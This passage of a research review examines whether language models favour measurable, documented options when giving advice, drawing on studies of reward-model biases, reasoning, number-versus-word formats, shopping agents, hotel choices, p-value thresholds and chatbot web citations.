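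The reward models also scored vague answers higher than specific ones, which runs against the hypothesis. In this experiment, a vague answer makes several broad claims, such as that exercise helps with weight and supports health, while a specific one explains that exercise reduces a particular kind of fat and so lowers the risk of diabetes. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that raters penalise vague statements less because they are harder to prove wrong. If so, including a figure that raters can check can count against an answer, because they may find that it is wrong. A vague claim, such as that mentoring builds confidence and strengthens the community, would benefit from this bias.

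A penalty for sounding unsure could do more to favour the tutoring. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on questions with known answers. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" before the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one by 22.6% on average. All five also scored plain wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones. An honest case for the mentoring needs many hedges because it relies on the head's impressions, whereas published gains allow a confident case for the tutoring. A language model that has learned to avoid hedging might therefore recommend whichever option it can describe confidently, even if no rater cared about measurement. The paper did not test recommendations, so this link to advice is a guess. A penalty for hedging is compatible with the preference for vagueness, since an answer can be both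 vague and confident.

Trying to correct these biases can also reverse them. In the same study, an older reward model favoured long-winded answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that preference, penalised length so heavily that they sometimes scored a shorter wrong answer above a longer correct one. A developer who tried to correct a bias towards measurable options by penalising answers with figures in them could overcorrect in the same way.

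Raters may not know what they are rewarding. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed a survey in which 1,396 people first stated how much seven qualities of an answer mattered to them and then scored 29,347 answers from 21 models. They rated helpfulness and factual accuracy most important, at about 90 out of 100. Yet features the survey never mentioned, such as length, formatting and the language of refusals, were at least as strongly associated with the scores as text-based measures of the seven qualities. Stated priorities still had some bearing on the scores, because people who cared about a quality favoured answers from models that others perceived as strong on it. But a developer would learn little about whether ratings favour measurable options by asking the raters whether they do.

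A reward model can also amplify preferences it learned from people, or acquire ones they never had. Across the five features that Bharadwaj and colleagues exaggerated, the correlation with human preferences was slightly negative, at −0.12, while the correlation with a reward model's preferences was 0.36. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) separates a reward model's internal activity into features that people can interpret. The features that raise the score include one for mathematical reasoning and numerical calculation and another for guidance and encouragement, so the model doesn't reward only numerical content.

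Some of these preferences come from pretraining, because a reward model is usually a pretrained language model that has been trained further. Christian and colleagues had ten leading reward models, built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama, score single-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models ranked words such as "success" and "skills" higher than the Gemma-based models did, and words such as "love" and "friends" lower. In an earlier comparison of two reward models that one developer had trained on the same human preferences, one ranked "Freedom" first and the other ranked "Love" first. Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the underlying pretrained models, and it persisted when they trained their own reward models on identical data.

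So a tilt in a reward model would not prove that raters caused it. A researcher could test this with the crossed design that Itzhak and colleagues used, training reward models from each of two pretrained models on each of two sets of ratings, to see whether the tilt followed the ratings. The test answers would need to match in length, confidence and organisation, with one recommending the tutoring and the other the mentoring. If raters are the source, the language model saved after preference training should also tilt more than the version saved before it.

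### Practice on checkable tasks

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards relies on problems that a computer can mark, such as an equation with a known solution. For tasks without a single right answer, developers can write a list of criteria, called a rubric, and have another model award points for each one an answer meets.

School maths problems illustrate how this might tilt advice towards measurable options. A problem states the quantities needed, and the rest of the story is usually irrelevant, so a model that learns to extract the numbers and ignore everything else will often be right. If it brought the same habit to the head's question, it would extract the test gains and ignore her account of the mentors. Tasks graded by rubric are closer to advice. A criterion such as "supports the recommendation with evidence" is easy to mark as met when an answer quotes a published gain,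 and harder when it relies on a remark about two pupils. The rubric, a proxy for good advice, can therefore favour measurable options even if none of its criteria mentions measurement.

None of the studies discussed here measured whether a habit learned on checkable tasks carries over to advice. Itzhak and colleagues did not include reinforcement learning, and the studies of reward models examined scores rather than the advice that models later gave. A habit could carry over because the same network solves equations and advises schools. But a model can usually recognise which kind of task it has, so it may keep the habits separate. Practice in careful reasoning could even reduce a tilt towards measurable options, if it made a model more likely to notice that the mentoring has never had a trial, rather than treating it as if it had failed one.

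To test this, a developer could train copies of one model for equally long on different material: maths and code with automatic checks, open questions that a model marks against a rubric, and ordinary text with no marking. All the copies would then answer the same advice questions. If practice on checkable tasks is responsible, the copy trained on maths and code should favour measurable options more than the copy trained on ordinary text, although neither has practised giving advice. If only the copy trained with rubrics favoured them, that would instead be a reason to examine the rubrics' criteria and the model that applied them.

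### Reasons that can be put into words

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the answer depends partly on what they have written. A gain in test scores is easy to state in that reasoning. The head's sense of which pupil would take to which mentor may be hard to put into words, and if she can describe it only vaguely, the model has little to reason with.

Psychologists have found that people can choose worse when they state their reasons. In *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991), 49 college students rated strawberry jams, and those who analysed why they liked or disliked each jam agreed less with experts' ratings than those who did not. In a second study, 243 students chose college courses. Some analysed their reasons and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion than those of students who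 did neither. Wilson and Schooler suggest that analysing reasons draws attention to the wrong criteria, and that evaluating many attributes makes the options seem more alike.

Agreement with experts is a questionable test of whether someone has chosen a good jam, so a later experiment asked people how satisfied they were with their choices. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) offered 43 students a free poster, either a painting by Monet or Van Gogh or one of three humorous pictures. Some students gave reasons for their preferences before choosing. Of these, 64% took a painting, compared with 95% of the others. About three weeks later, the students who had given reasons were less satisfied with their posters. Wilson and colleagues argue that people who look for reasons find ones that are "easy to verbalize" and sound plausible,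 even if these had little to do with their first reaction. The experiment did not involve numbers, so it supports a pull towards what people can put into words but does not show a specific pull towards what they can measure.

The famous jam result is open to doubt. According to the MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, students' rankings had a correlation of 0.55 with the experts' when they gave no reasons and 0.11 when they did. But most of the students who gave reasons tasted all five jams first, so they may have struggled to remember them. In an early version, five students explained their reaction to each jam right after tasting it, and their rankings were closer to the experts', but five students are too few to be conclusive.

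Reasoning can harm language models' performance on some of the tasks where deliberation makes people worse, although models don't forget earlier items or lose a first reaction in the way that people do. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) tested models on six kinds of such task and found large losses on three. In one, a model had to learn the labels of ten vehicles over repeated passes through a list. One feature matched the label 80% of the time, while each vehicle's unique colour identified it exactly. GPT-4o needed 2.9 passes on average when it answered directly and 12.5 when it reasoned first. With reasoning, it stayed at about eight correct out of ten over many passes, apparently because it kept applying the general rule even though its prompt included the correct labels from earlier passes. This resembles a preference for a uniform rule over knowledge of particular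 cases.

The task most like advice, choosing the best of four apartments from written statements about many features, gave a different result. When the best apartment was clearly better than the next, reasoning raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 81% to 95% and GPT-4o's from 80% to 87%. Llama 3.1 70B did worse with reasoning, largely because it often failed to give an answer afterwards. But each merit of an apartment was stated in its own sentence, so the task did not test what happens to merits that are hard to state.

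Results for newer models are also mixed. *BrainBench* (2026) found that extended thinking helped with questions about what people intend, where the literal reading is misleading, but hurt on some trick questions and on everyday physics. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), longer deliberation was associated with failure on tasks that required inferring other people's beliefs. Reasoning evidently doesn't always harm judgements about people or always improve calculations.

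Even when a model's reasoning mentions the test gains, the gains may not have decided the matter. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, compared the reasons that models gave with the reasons that best explained their choices. Each problem offered two options with four attributes, such as a drug's efficacy, safety, durability and ease of adherence, each rated low, medium or high. They tested four families of models, with and without thinking, and fitted this equation to each one's choices:

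log-odds of choosing A = β₀ + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃ + β₄d₄

Each d is option A's advantage on one attribute, and each β is the weight on that attribute inferred from the model's choices. The fitted equations predicted 80.4% of choices on new problems. The attribute the model named as most important was the one that contributed most in the equation only 61.0% of the time.

In some of the mismatches, two attributes contributed almost equally. But in 314 cases where the named attribute differed from the one identified by the equation, removing the equation's attribute from the problem changed the choice 59.2% of the time, while removing the named one changed it 36.0% of the time. With thinking turned on, the two attributes matched more often in three of the four families and less often in the fourth. The experiment doesn't show whether models have a legibility tilt, because every attribute was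 given as low, medium or high, which made them all equally legible. Researchers could use the same equation to help measure a tilt by comparing an attribute's weight when the problem gives it as a rating with its weight when an anecdote conveys the same information.

Training can make models better at reporting how much weight they give to different attributes when they choose. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of GPT-4o on the choices of 100 imaginary people, each with random weights for five attributes of something such as a flat or a refrigerator. This training never included the weights. The weights that the models then reported correlated at about 0.5 with those implied by their choices, and further training on accurate reports raised this to about 0.75. If a model reports that it gives test gains no extra weight, that is therefore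 some evidence, but a count of its choices is better evidence.

Written reasoning is the easiest of the four possible sources to test, because researchers can compare the same model's advice with reasoning turned on and off. If reasoning causes the tilt toward measurable options, turning it off should shrink the tilt across many kinds of decision at once. This comparison can't by itself separate the effect of reasoning from that of reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, since developers often use that training to teach models to reason. Researchers can also prompt a model that has had no reinforcement learning to write out its reasoning. If its advice shows the tilt too, reinforcement learning isn't needed to explain it.

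Researchers could also delete the sentence about test gains from the model's reasoning, leave the gains in the question, and let the model continue from there. If the recommendation moves towards the mentoring, the written reasons were contributing to the preference for the measurable option. If it stays the same, the sentence may only have justified a preference the model already had.

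## Do models give numbers more weight than words?

A head teacher comparing the tutoring with the mentoring has numbers for one and words for the other, but the facts about each also differ, so her choice alone wouldn't show whether she gave the numbers extra weight simply because they were numbers. A format-swap test keeps the facts the same and changes only how they are written. One group sees the first attribute in numbers and the second in words, and another group sees the formats reversed. Researchers have run such tests on thousands of people. Nobody appears to have published one on language models, although similar experiments may exist under other names. The existing experiments on models varied prices, ratings, endorsements and descriptions, so they provide only indirect evidence on this question.

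### What people do when the format changes

*Does counting change what counts?* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2024) reports 21 preregistered experiments with more than 23,000 participants. In one, 2,000 people imagined being managers deciding which of two software engineers to promote. The first engineer had a 95% chance of advancing through the ranks and a 70% chance of staying with the firm. For the second, the figures were 80% and 90%. Some participants saw phrases in place of some or all of the percentages, such as "almost certain" for 95% and "likely" for 70%. The instructions told participants which percentage each phrase stood for, so every version contained the same information.

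| Likelihoods shown as numbers | Participants who chose the first engineer |
|---|---|
| Advancement only | 44.2% |
| Neither | 32.7% |
| Both | 27.9% |
| Retention only | 21.8% |

The first engineer's strength was advancement. The share who chose this engineer was twice as high when only advancement was shown as a number as when only retention was. When both attributes had the same format, using numbers rather than words made no significant difference. A number therefore gained weight only when the other attribute was described in words, which suggests a simple remedy of presenting both in the same format.

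When only advancement was given as a number, 44.2% of participants chose the engineer who was stronger on advancement. When only retention was given as a number, 78.2% chose the one who was stronger on retention. The average is 61.2%. It would have been 50% if the format had made no difference, so the tilt, in the sense used earlier, is about 11 percentage points. Better evidence can't justify any of this tilt, because the facts were identical in both cases.

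The effect persisted when participants had money at stake. In another experiment, 1,000 people each hired a worker and earned a bonus that depended on the worker's score in a trivia game. They saw each candidate's scores in a maths game and in a game about judging angles, one as a number and the other as a bar graph. Participants chose the candidate who was better at maths 66.5% of the time when the maths score was shown as a number, and 54.5% of the time when the angles score was. Maths scores predicted trivia scores better than angles scores did, so participants who saw the angles score as a number earned 6% less.

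Chang and colleagues attribute much of the effect to the ease of comparing numbers. People can quickly see that 95% is 15 points more than 80%, but they have to think about how far "almost certain" is from "a very good chance". To test this, the researchers asked 2,000 people to choose between two proposals for a public park, one with a greater benefit to the community and the other more efficient. With scores such as 75/100 and 25/100, 84.1% chose the more beneficial park when benefit was given as a number, compared with 75.0% when efficiency was. The researchers then replaced these scores with 51/68 and 23/92, which have the same values but are harder to compare. The advantage of the numeric attribute disappeared and even reversed slightly, with 72.7% choosing the more beneficial park when benefit was given as a number and 78.4% when efficiency was.

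In a representative sample of 602 Americans choosing a charity, the effect was larger among people who said they were comfortable with numbers. Scores on a short maths test made no clear difference, which suggests that the effect did not come from mathematical skill.

The *Supplementary Materials for “Does counting change what counts?”* list explanations that the researchers consider ruled out. One is that people take a number as a hint that an attribute is important. But when 500 people compared restaurants by price and travelling time, about three-quarters considered price more important whichever of the two was the number. Another is that numbers seem more precise, but the effect persisted when participants saw a range of prices instead of a single figure. The researchers did not test whether people trust numeric information more. They suggest that the effect could reverse where relying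 on numbers feels distasteful, as in a choice between romantic partners.

In a much smaller test, reported in *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed six recruitment specialists pairs of model-written summaries of the same CV. In some pairs, the only difference was that one summary used quantities to describe the candidate's achievements. Four of the six specialists preferred the summaries with quantities and one preferred those without. Six people are too few to establish how recruiters in general behave, and the test did not measure how models weigh quantities. At most, the result is a reason to check whether the people who rate models' answers share this preference.

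People favour numbers because they are easy to compare, but models may not share this reason, because they do not always find the comparison easy. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) tested whether models with seven or eight billion parameters, small by current standards, could state which of two numbers in different notations was larger. They were right only 50–70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, although the answer could be read more accurately from their internal activity. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked models questions such as whether the Danube or the Nile is longer, and found that the answers often contradicted figures the models had learned. If models do give numbers extra weight, they may have learned to do so from text written by people who do.

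### What shopping agents respond to

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on how models weigh ratings and prices. In more than 80,000 trials, 17 models acted as shoppers in a simulated online shop. In each trial, a model looked at the pages of two products of the same kind and put one in its basket. The products' ratings were within ten points of each other on a 100-point scale, and the more expensive product cost at most 50% more. In the main experiment, the instructions didn't mention what the user cared about.

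In 14 of the 17 models, a higher rating raised a product's chance of selection by 34 to 81 percentage points. Among thirty people who chose between the same products, the effect was 5 points, too small to distinguish from zero. When the researchers chose pairs with equal ratings, price usually had a larger effect. The cheaper product's advantage rose from 15 to 83 points for OpenAI's o3 and from 30 to 93 for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, though it fell from 33 to 20 for Claude Sonnet 4. The advantage disappeared when the researchers also made the displayed prices equal, which shows that the models had been responding to the price itself rather than to some other feature of cheap products.

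Larger differences in price or rating did not affect the models' choices much more than smaller ones did. Most models behaved as if they followed a short list of rules, choosing the higher-rated product and, if the ratings were equal, the cheaper one. A human shopper who cares about ratings might still accept a slightly lower rating for a product that suits them better.

Price and rating were both numbers in every trial, so these results can't show whether models give numbers more weight than words. The researchers never described a rating in words to see whether its influence fell. Someone shopping for a stranger also has good reason to choose the better-rated or cheaper of two similar products. Models followed these cues more consistently than people did, which is not necessarily a mistake. But Cherep and colleagues point out that customer ratings are often a poor guide to quality, which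 is a reason not to treat them as decisive.

The researchers also added short messages to some of the product pages. The most effective one contained no number and described the product as the top pick of Wirecutter, a product-review site. An offer of two for the price of one came second, followed by "This product is a best seller!" That phrase had more influence than a message that more than 50,000 customers had bought the product. The comparison is not a clean test of format, because a best seller could have had more or fewer than 50,000 buyers. Still, a model that always gave numbers more weight than words should have responded more to the figure.

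In a further experiment with six models, the researchers added a sentence about the user, for example that they were on a tight budget or did not care much what other customers thought. The stated preference then dominated the choice. When the user distrusted experts, expert recommendations lost nearly all their influence, while price and rating kept theirs. So the strong response to ratings is partly a default for when models have no information about the user. A head teacher who writes that bringing absent pupils back matters more than test scores might get quite different advice from one who only asks which programme is better. But the shoppers' preferences all concerned things shown on the product pages, such as a price or a recommendation. It would be harder for a model to act on a preference for something that neither option's description covers.

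Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, made it possible to compare the influence of a number with that of a phrase on one scale. Their mock shop displayed eight products at a time. They randomly changed the products' positions, prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and gave some products a badge such as "Overall Pick". They then fitted a standard model of choice to the results:

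probability of choosing product j = exp(Uⱼ) / [exp(U₁) + … + exp(U₈)]

U is a product's attractiveness, the sum of its attributes, each multiplied by its weight. Dividing the weight on the badge by the weight on one star of rating gives the number of stars the badge is worth. The middle columns of the table are for a product that the model would otherwise choose 10% of the time.

| Model | Chosen with 0.1 more stars | Chosen with an "Overall Pick" badge | Badge is worth |
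|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15.4% | 24.3% | 0.22 stars |
| GPT-4.1 | 20.3% | 19.9% | 0.10 stars |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.0% | 42.6% | 0.35 stars |

A two-word badge therefore helped a product as much as a tenth of a star with GPT-4.1, and several times as much with Gemini. The wording of product descriptions also mattered. When another model rewrote one product's description without inventing any features, that product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on which model made the purchases.

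These models sometimes chose the wrong product when a number should have decided the choice. In one test, the listings were identical except that one was rated 0.1 stars higher. GPT-4o failed to choose it 71.7% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 about 29% and GPT-4.1 about 15%. Larger differences in rating reduced these errors. The models also did not react unusually strongly to price. A 1% increase in price reduced a product's sales by roughly 1.6% to 2.2%, which Allouah and colleagues describe as broadly similar to estimates for human shoppers.

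The shopping experiments are evidence against the idea that models always put numbers first, but the influence of a badge is compatible with a general tilt towards legible options. "Overall Pick" is a phrase, but it looks like the result of a rule that the shop applies to every product, and a Wirecutter recommendation is a published judgement that anyone can look up. Both are far more legible than a head teacher's impression of the mentors. The experiments don't settle whether models favour recognised endorsements over private knowledge.

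### How much a view is worth

Some features of a hotel room, such as the view, are harder to measure than a rating. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026), three models each made 240 choices, each between two hotel rooms in Hong Kong that differed in price, floor, view, cancellation terms and other features. The researchers used these choices to estimate how much weight each model gave to price and to each of the other features. The ratio of a feature's weight to the weight on price, adjusted for units, is the model's willingness to pay for that feature, which is the extra price at which it would be indifferent between having the feature and going without it.

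The researchers compared the results with those of a 2015 study in which Masiero and colleagues asked people about the same features. The models' figures below are in Hong Kong dollars per night, averaged over two runs with the rooms in opposite orders.

| Feature | People | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 771 | 352 | 240 | 252 |
| Each floor higher | 22 | 18 | 7 | 11 |
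| Access to the hotel club | 437 | 1,701 | 1,411 | 787 |
| Free cancellation | 122 | 1,425 | 730 | 421 |

These results only partly fit the hypothesis. All three models valued the view at less than half of what people would pay, and they would pay far more than people for free cancellation, which a contract can specify exactly. But a model that gave too much weight to numbers in general would give too much weight to the price, and so would pay little for anything. These models would pay more than people for two of the four features in the table, both described in words. The floor was the only feature other than price given as a number, and the models valued it less than people did, although only Gemini's figure for it was reliably different from zero.

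The length and tone of a description strongly affected how much the models valued what it described. The original prompt only mentioned the harbour view, but it explained that the club offered breakfast and evening cocktails in a panoramic restaurant. When Reusens and colleagues removed the explanation of the club, the value of club access fell by about half. When they added two sentences about beautiful boats and sunsets to the view, its value nearly doubled for Gemini and more than quadrupled for GPT-4o and Llama. That would put GPT-4o and Llama above the human figure and leave Gemini below it. The models may therefore have undervalued the view because the prompt said little about it, rather than because a view can't be measured.

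This matters for the head teacher because she controls the length of her account. If a model gives more weight to whatever she describes at length, three paragraphs about the mentors could outweigh a single published figure for the tutoring. A tutoring company can also supply three paragraphs, and they would probably be better written than hers.

Information about the guest changed the values even more than the wording did. When the guest was a student travelling as cheaply as possible, Gemini chose the cheaper room every time. When an employer was paying for everything and wanted the guest to be comfortable, the value Gemini placed on the view rose to more than HK$17,000 a night. The shopping models similarly treated a stated preference as an instruction to ignore nearly everything else. The human figures are only a rough guide, since they come from one hotel and from people choosing for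 themselves, whereas the models were choosing for someone else, with little or no information about that person.

### When a number becomes a rule

Models sometimes follow a rule about a number and ignore what the number means. Researchers often report a p-value, the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the one they observed if there were no real difference. By convention, they call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. The convention is useful for some purposes, but p-values of 0.049 and 0.051 are almost equally strong evidence.

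McShane, Gal and Duhachek (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania*, told models about a trial in which 52% of patients recovered on drug A and 44% on drug B, then asked whether a new patient would be more likely to recover on drug A. They varied only the p-value and repeated each question 100 times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered yes all 100 times when the p-value was 0.049, but never when it was 0.051, saying then that nobody could tell. If neither drug is favoured before the trial, the probability that drug A is better is one minus half the p-value, which is 97.55% in the first case and 97.45% in the second.

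The researchers also asked which drug the models would advise doctors to prescribe. Several models did better on this question. GPT-4 recommended drug A every time, whatever the p-value. But Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended it 100 times at a p-value of 0.049 and only 7 times at 0.051. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons before it answers, dropped from 100 to 18. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still recommended drug A 99 times at 0.051 but never at 0.099, although A was still about 95% likely to be better. When these models didn't recommend drug A, they said there was no difference between the drugs, which the trial did not show.

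Reminding the models of the American Statistical Association's principles did not help, even though one principle warns against basing decisions only on whether a p-value passes a threshold. Before the reminder, Claude 3 Haiku answered the question about the new patient correctly at every p-value. With all the principles in its prompt, it gave the right answer 100 times at 0.049 and never at 0.051. Human researchers make the same mistake, and models are trained on a great deal of their writing. The tests date from 2024 and early 2025, so current models may behave differently.

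Everything in the question was numerical, so the experiment does not compare numbers with words. It comes closer to testing a preference for uniform rules. The models would have given better advice if they had given more weight to the two recovery rates and less to a threshold that applies equally to every trial.

A rule of this kind can count against the measurable option. Suppose a trial finds that the tutoring raises test scores, with a p-value of 0.06. A model that treats this as proof of no effect would tell the head that the tutoring doesn't work, but it couldn't apply the same rule to the mentoring, which has never had a trial. Following the rule therefore favours the tutoring or the mentoring depending on which side of 0.05 the p-value falls. So a tendency to apply uniform rules and a tendency to prefer measured options could push the same piece of advice in opposite directions.

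### A format-swap test for models

The experiments on shopping and hotels show what a format-swap test for models would have to control. Suppose a school is choosing between programme A, which is more likely to raise test scores, and programme B, which is more likely to bring absent pupils back. As with the two engineers, a researcher would write four versions of the question: one with only the likelihood of higher scores as a number, one with only the likelihood of better attendance as a number, one with both as numbers and one with both as phrases. Each version would state which percentage every phrase stands for. The researcher could then fit this equation to the model's choices:

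log-odds of choosing A = a + g × F

F is 1 when only the likelihood of higher scores is given as a number, −1 when only the likelihood of better attendance is, and 0 when both have the same format. a measures how much the model prefers programme A on its merits, and g measures the effect of the format. For the people who chose between the engineers, the two mixed versions give g ≈ 0.52, so making an engineer's stronger attribute the only number multiplied the odds of choosing that engineer by about 1.7.

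Many models choose so consistently that a format effect could go unnoticed. If a model picks programme A 100 times out of 100 in every version, g looks like zero even if the model gives numbers extra weight, because A's merits are already enough to decide the choice. The researcher would therefore adjust the likelihoods until the model picks each programme about half the time when both attributes are numbers, before swapping the formats. Half of the trials should present programme B first, since the order of the options had large effects on several of the shopping models. The phrases and numbers should also appear in sentences of similar length and enthusiasm, to avoid repeating what happened with the harbour view.

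A further control could test the effect of irrelevant numbers. *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models* (2025) found that such numbers in a prompt can make models' answers less reliable, especially those of smaller models. The researcher could add a meaningless figure, such as a programme's reference number, to one option at a time. If this alone made the model choose that option more often, the model would be reacting to the presence of digits rather than to what they measure.

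A smaller tilt takes a larger experiment to detect. If models tilted as much as people did in the engineer experiment, about 65 choices in each of the two mixed versions would give an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. A tilt of two points, as in the example of 52 recommendations in 100, would need about 2,450 choices in each version. The choices should come from many different scenarios, because asking a model the same question thousands of times shows only how it handles that question.

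Replacing the round percentages with awkward fractions would test whether numbers get more weight because they are easier to compare. In people, the effect vanished when the fractions were hard to compare. If it shrank only in models that struggle with such fractions, ease of comparison would probably be the cause for models too. A model that makes many mistakes with the fractions but still shows the full effect would more likely be imitating how people write about numbers.

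Even a well-run test of this kind would cover only part of the head's problem, because her account of the mentors, unlike the test's phrases, has no agreed percentage. The researcher could move closer to her situation in steps, first leaving out the list of percentages, then replacing the phrase with a short description of which pupils came back. At each step the words would carry less exact information than the number, so giving the number some extra weight would be justified, and it would be harder to tell how much of the model's preference was bias. A model could also pass the first version of the test, with g close to zero, and still recommend the tutoring too often because the mentoring has no figure to put into words.

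## Do models favour documented sources and checkable criteria?

A model that gave numbers and words equal weight could still have a legibility tilt, because it might favour whatever somebody has written down or whatever a reader can check. Researchers can observe this by studying which pages chatbots cite when searching the web and which faults they criticise when reviewing scientific papers.

### How a page gets into an answer

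If the head teacher asks a chatbot with web access which programme to fund, the model turns her question into several search queries, reads the ranked pages that a search system returns, and cites a few. The search can find the tutoring company's page, which includes an evaluation, but it can't find the mentoring, which is recorded only in a rota on a noticeboard.

In 2023, Aggarwal and colleagues proposed generative engine optimisation, which means rewriting web pages to make them more prominent in AI answers. Their suggestions included adding statistics, quotations from authorities and citations of other sources. According to *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026), Aggarwal's team showed that adding citations could increase a fifth-ranked page's presence by up to 115%. But this early work gave the model a fixed set of pages, so it could not show whether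 a search would have found the rewritten page.

Guerra and colleagues examined real ChatGPT searches, using logs of which pages each search returned and which the answer cited. The searches were for BrowseComp, a set of hard research questions with lists of relevant pages. They compared 894 relevant pages that the search returned with 4,153 that it did not, and 229 pages that ChatGPT cited with 9,358 that it retrieved but did not cite. For each comparison they fitted the kind of log-odds equation that Freedman and Toni used, with 15 yes-or-no page features. The table shows how much each of six features multiplies the odds of a page being returned or cited when the other features stay the same. An asterisk marks results too close to 1 to distinguish from no effect.

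| Feature of the page | Odds that the search returns it | Odds that ChatGPT cites it once retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics near the top | 2.11 | 1.17 |
| Citations of outside sources | 1.34 | 1.22 |
| Accurate technical terms | 2.26 | 1.71 |
| Quotation from a named expert | 0.87 | 0.89* |
| Clear details of author and date | 0.88 | 0.91* |
| Explanations in plain language | 0.94* | 0.53 |

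Pages with statistics had about twice the odds of being retrieved, but statistics made much less difference to whether ChatGPT then cited them. On average it cited 2.4% of the pages it retrieved, and the multiplier of 1.17 for statistics would raise that to 2.8%. The results favour only some kinds of documentation, as pages with expert quotations or details of the author were slightly less likely to be retrieved.

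The questions may explain part of the advantage of statistics. One resembles a football quiz, with clues about yellow cards, substitutions and the minute of an injury. Pages full of figures are likely to match such a question. They would have less of an advantage if someone asked which mentor would suit a withdrawn child.

*SAGEO Arena* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rewriting a page changes how often a model cites it. The researchers built a search engine over 171,003 web documents and had GPT-5-mini write the answers. For each query, they picked a page that had reached the model, rewrote it, put it back and ran the query again. The answers cited the original pages 50% of the time. The rate was 48% after the researchers added statistics to the main text, 48% after they added citations and 47% after they added quotations. Making the prose more fluent left the rate almost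 unchanged.

The study design accounts for part of these losses. Every page started among the ten that the model read, so a rewrite could push a page out of that group but could not bring a new one in. Adding statistics pushed out 10% of the pages. Of those that stayed, about 53% were cited (48/90), an apparent gain, but the figure for the fluency rewrite, which pushed out almost the same share, was about 55%. There is therefore no sign that GPT-5-mini favoured added statistics over an ordinary improvement in style.

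Statistics did help when Kim and colleagues put them in a page's title, headings and other descriptive fields, raising the citation rate to 54%. Rewriting those fields for fluency raised it to 53%. Most of the benefit seems to have come from the search, which matched keywords and so returned pages with informative titles more often. For shopping queries, such as requests for gift ideas, every type of rewrite lowered the citation rate. Kim and colleagues suggest that the rewritten pages fit the casual tone of these queries less well.

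Public chatbots show a similar pattern. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, collected 468,037 citations over 90 days from answers to questions about home internet and business software. In the home-internet data, pages with a block of frequently asked questions had 18.1% more citations than other pages. This advantage disappeared when the researchers compared pages only with others on the same website, because the websites that chatbots cite most also use such blocks more. Tables, lists and author details made no reliable difference either. Pages were cited more when their title and text matched the question.

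Moore and Dunne (2026), in *What Drives Citations in Production Large Language Models?*, reached much the same conclusion from about two million citations, though they work for a company that measures how often chatbots cite its clients. Chen and Koudas's results are evidence against a general preference for pages that look organised and accountable, but not against a preference for numbers, because the two researchers did not test statistics or quotations.

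### The search engine's preference and the model's

A chatbot could cite many pages with statistics because its search system returns them, even if the model doesn't favour them. To separate the effect of the search from that of the model, Chen and Koudas sent the home-internet questions to the models again and recorded the searches. ChatGPT cited only pages that its search had returned. Among pages on the same website, how often a page came up and how often it came near the top explained 32% of the variation in citations, while the pages' features explained 2.8%. Some of this difference is unavoidable, since ChatGPT can't cite a page that never comes up. But the result also means that a pattern in the citations can arise before the model has read any pages.

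The model still influences the search, because it writes the queries. When ChatGPT would have recommended a brand from memory, it included that brand in its queries in 67% of cases, compared with 11% otherwise. A tutoring chain that appears often in the training text could therefore gain an advantage over the mentors in the search too.

The model's own preference is easier to see when it chooses between pages that the search ranked equally. Compared with other such pages, a Reddit thread had 0.30 times the odds of being cited by ChatGPT, and a company's own page had 1.71 times the odds. A Reddit thread is probably the closest thing online to the head's knowledge of her mentors, since people describe their own experiences without a common scale. These odds are the best evidence in these studies that a model passes over informal knowledge. But they could also arise because an internet company's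 own page is the original source for its prices and speeds. The pattern may not hold for other systems either, since Gemini took 13% of its citations from Reddit.

Chen and Koudas also tested whether a recognised publisher gives a source more influence. They gave small models from OpenAI and Google fixed descriptions of five products, with one outside excerpt about each, and showed or hid the names of the brands and publishers. Showing the publishers' names changed the models' top three only 1.3 and 1.6 times as much as repeating the prompt did, while showing the brands' names changed it 2.1 and 3.3 times as much. The shopping agents that favoured Wirecutter's top pick may therefore have responded more to the words "top pick" than to Wirecutter's name.

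Having any documentation at all mattered far more than its style. Among little-known software vendors, ChatGPT had 39.7 times the odds of naming a vendor when it also cited an independent page mentioning that vendor. For large internet providers the figure was 4.2, since the model could often name those from memory. The mentors are like a small vendor that nobody has written about. The model could leave them out without having any preference, because no adviser can recommend a programme it has no information about. If the head describes the mentoring in her question, the model can recommend it, but the search will still find outside support only for the tutoring.

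None of these studies fully isolated the model's preference for statistics. An experimenter could do so by running a format-swap test on the pages themselves and showing them to the model in random order. The order should be random because OpenAI's small model cited the same source in 60% of answers when it came first and 43% when it came last. The experimenter should also record what the model recommends, since it may cite the tutoring company's page for a fact and still advise the head to fund the mentoring.

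### What happens if writers adapt

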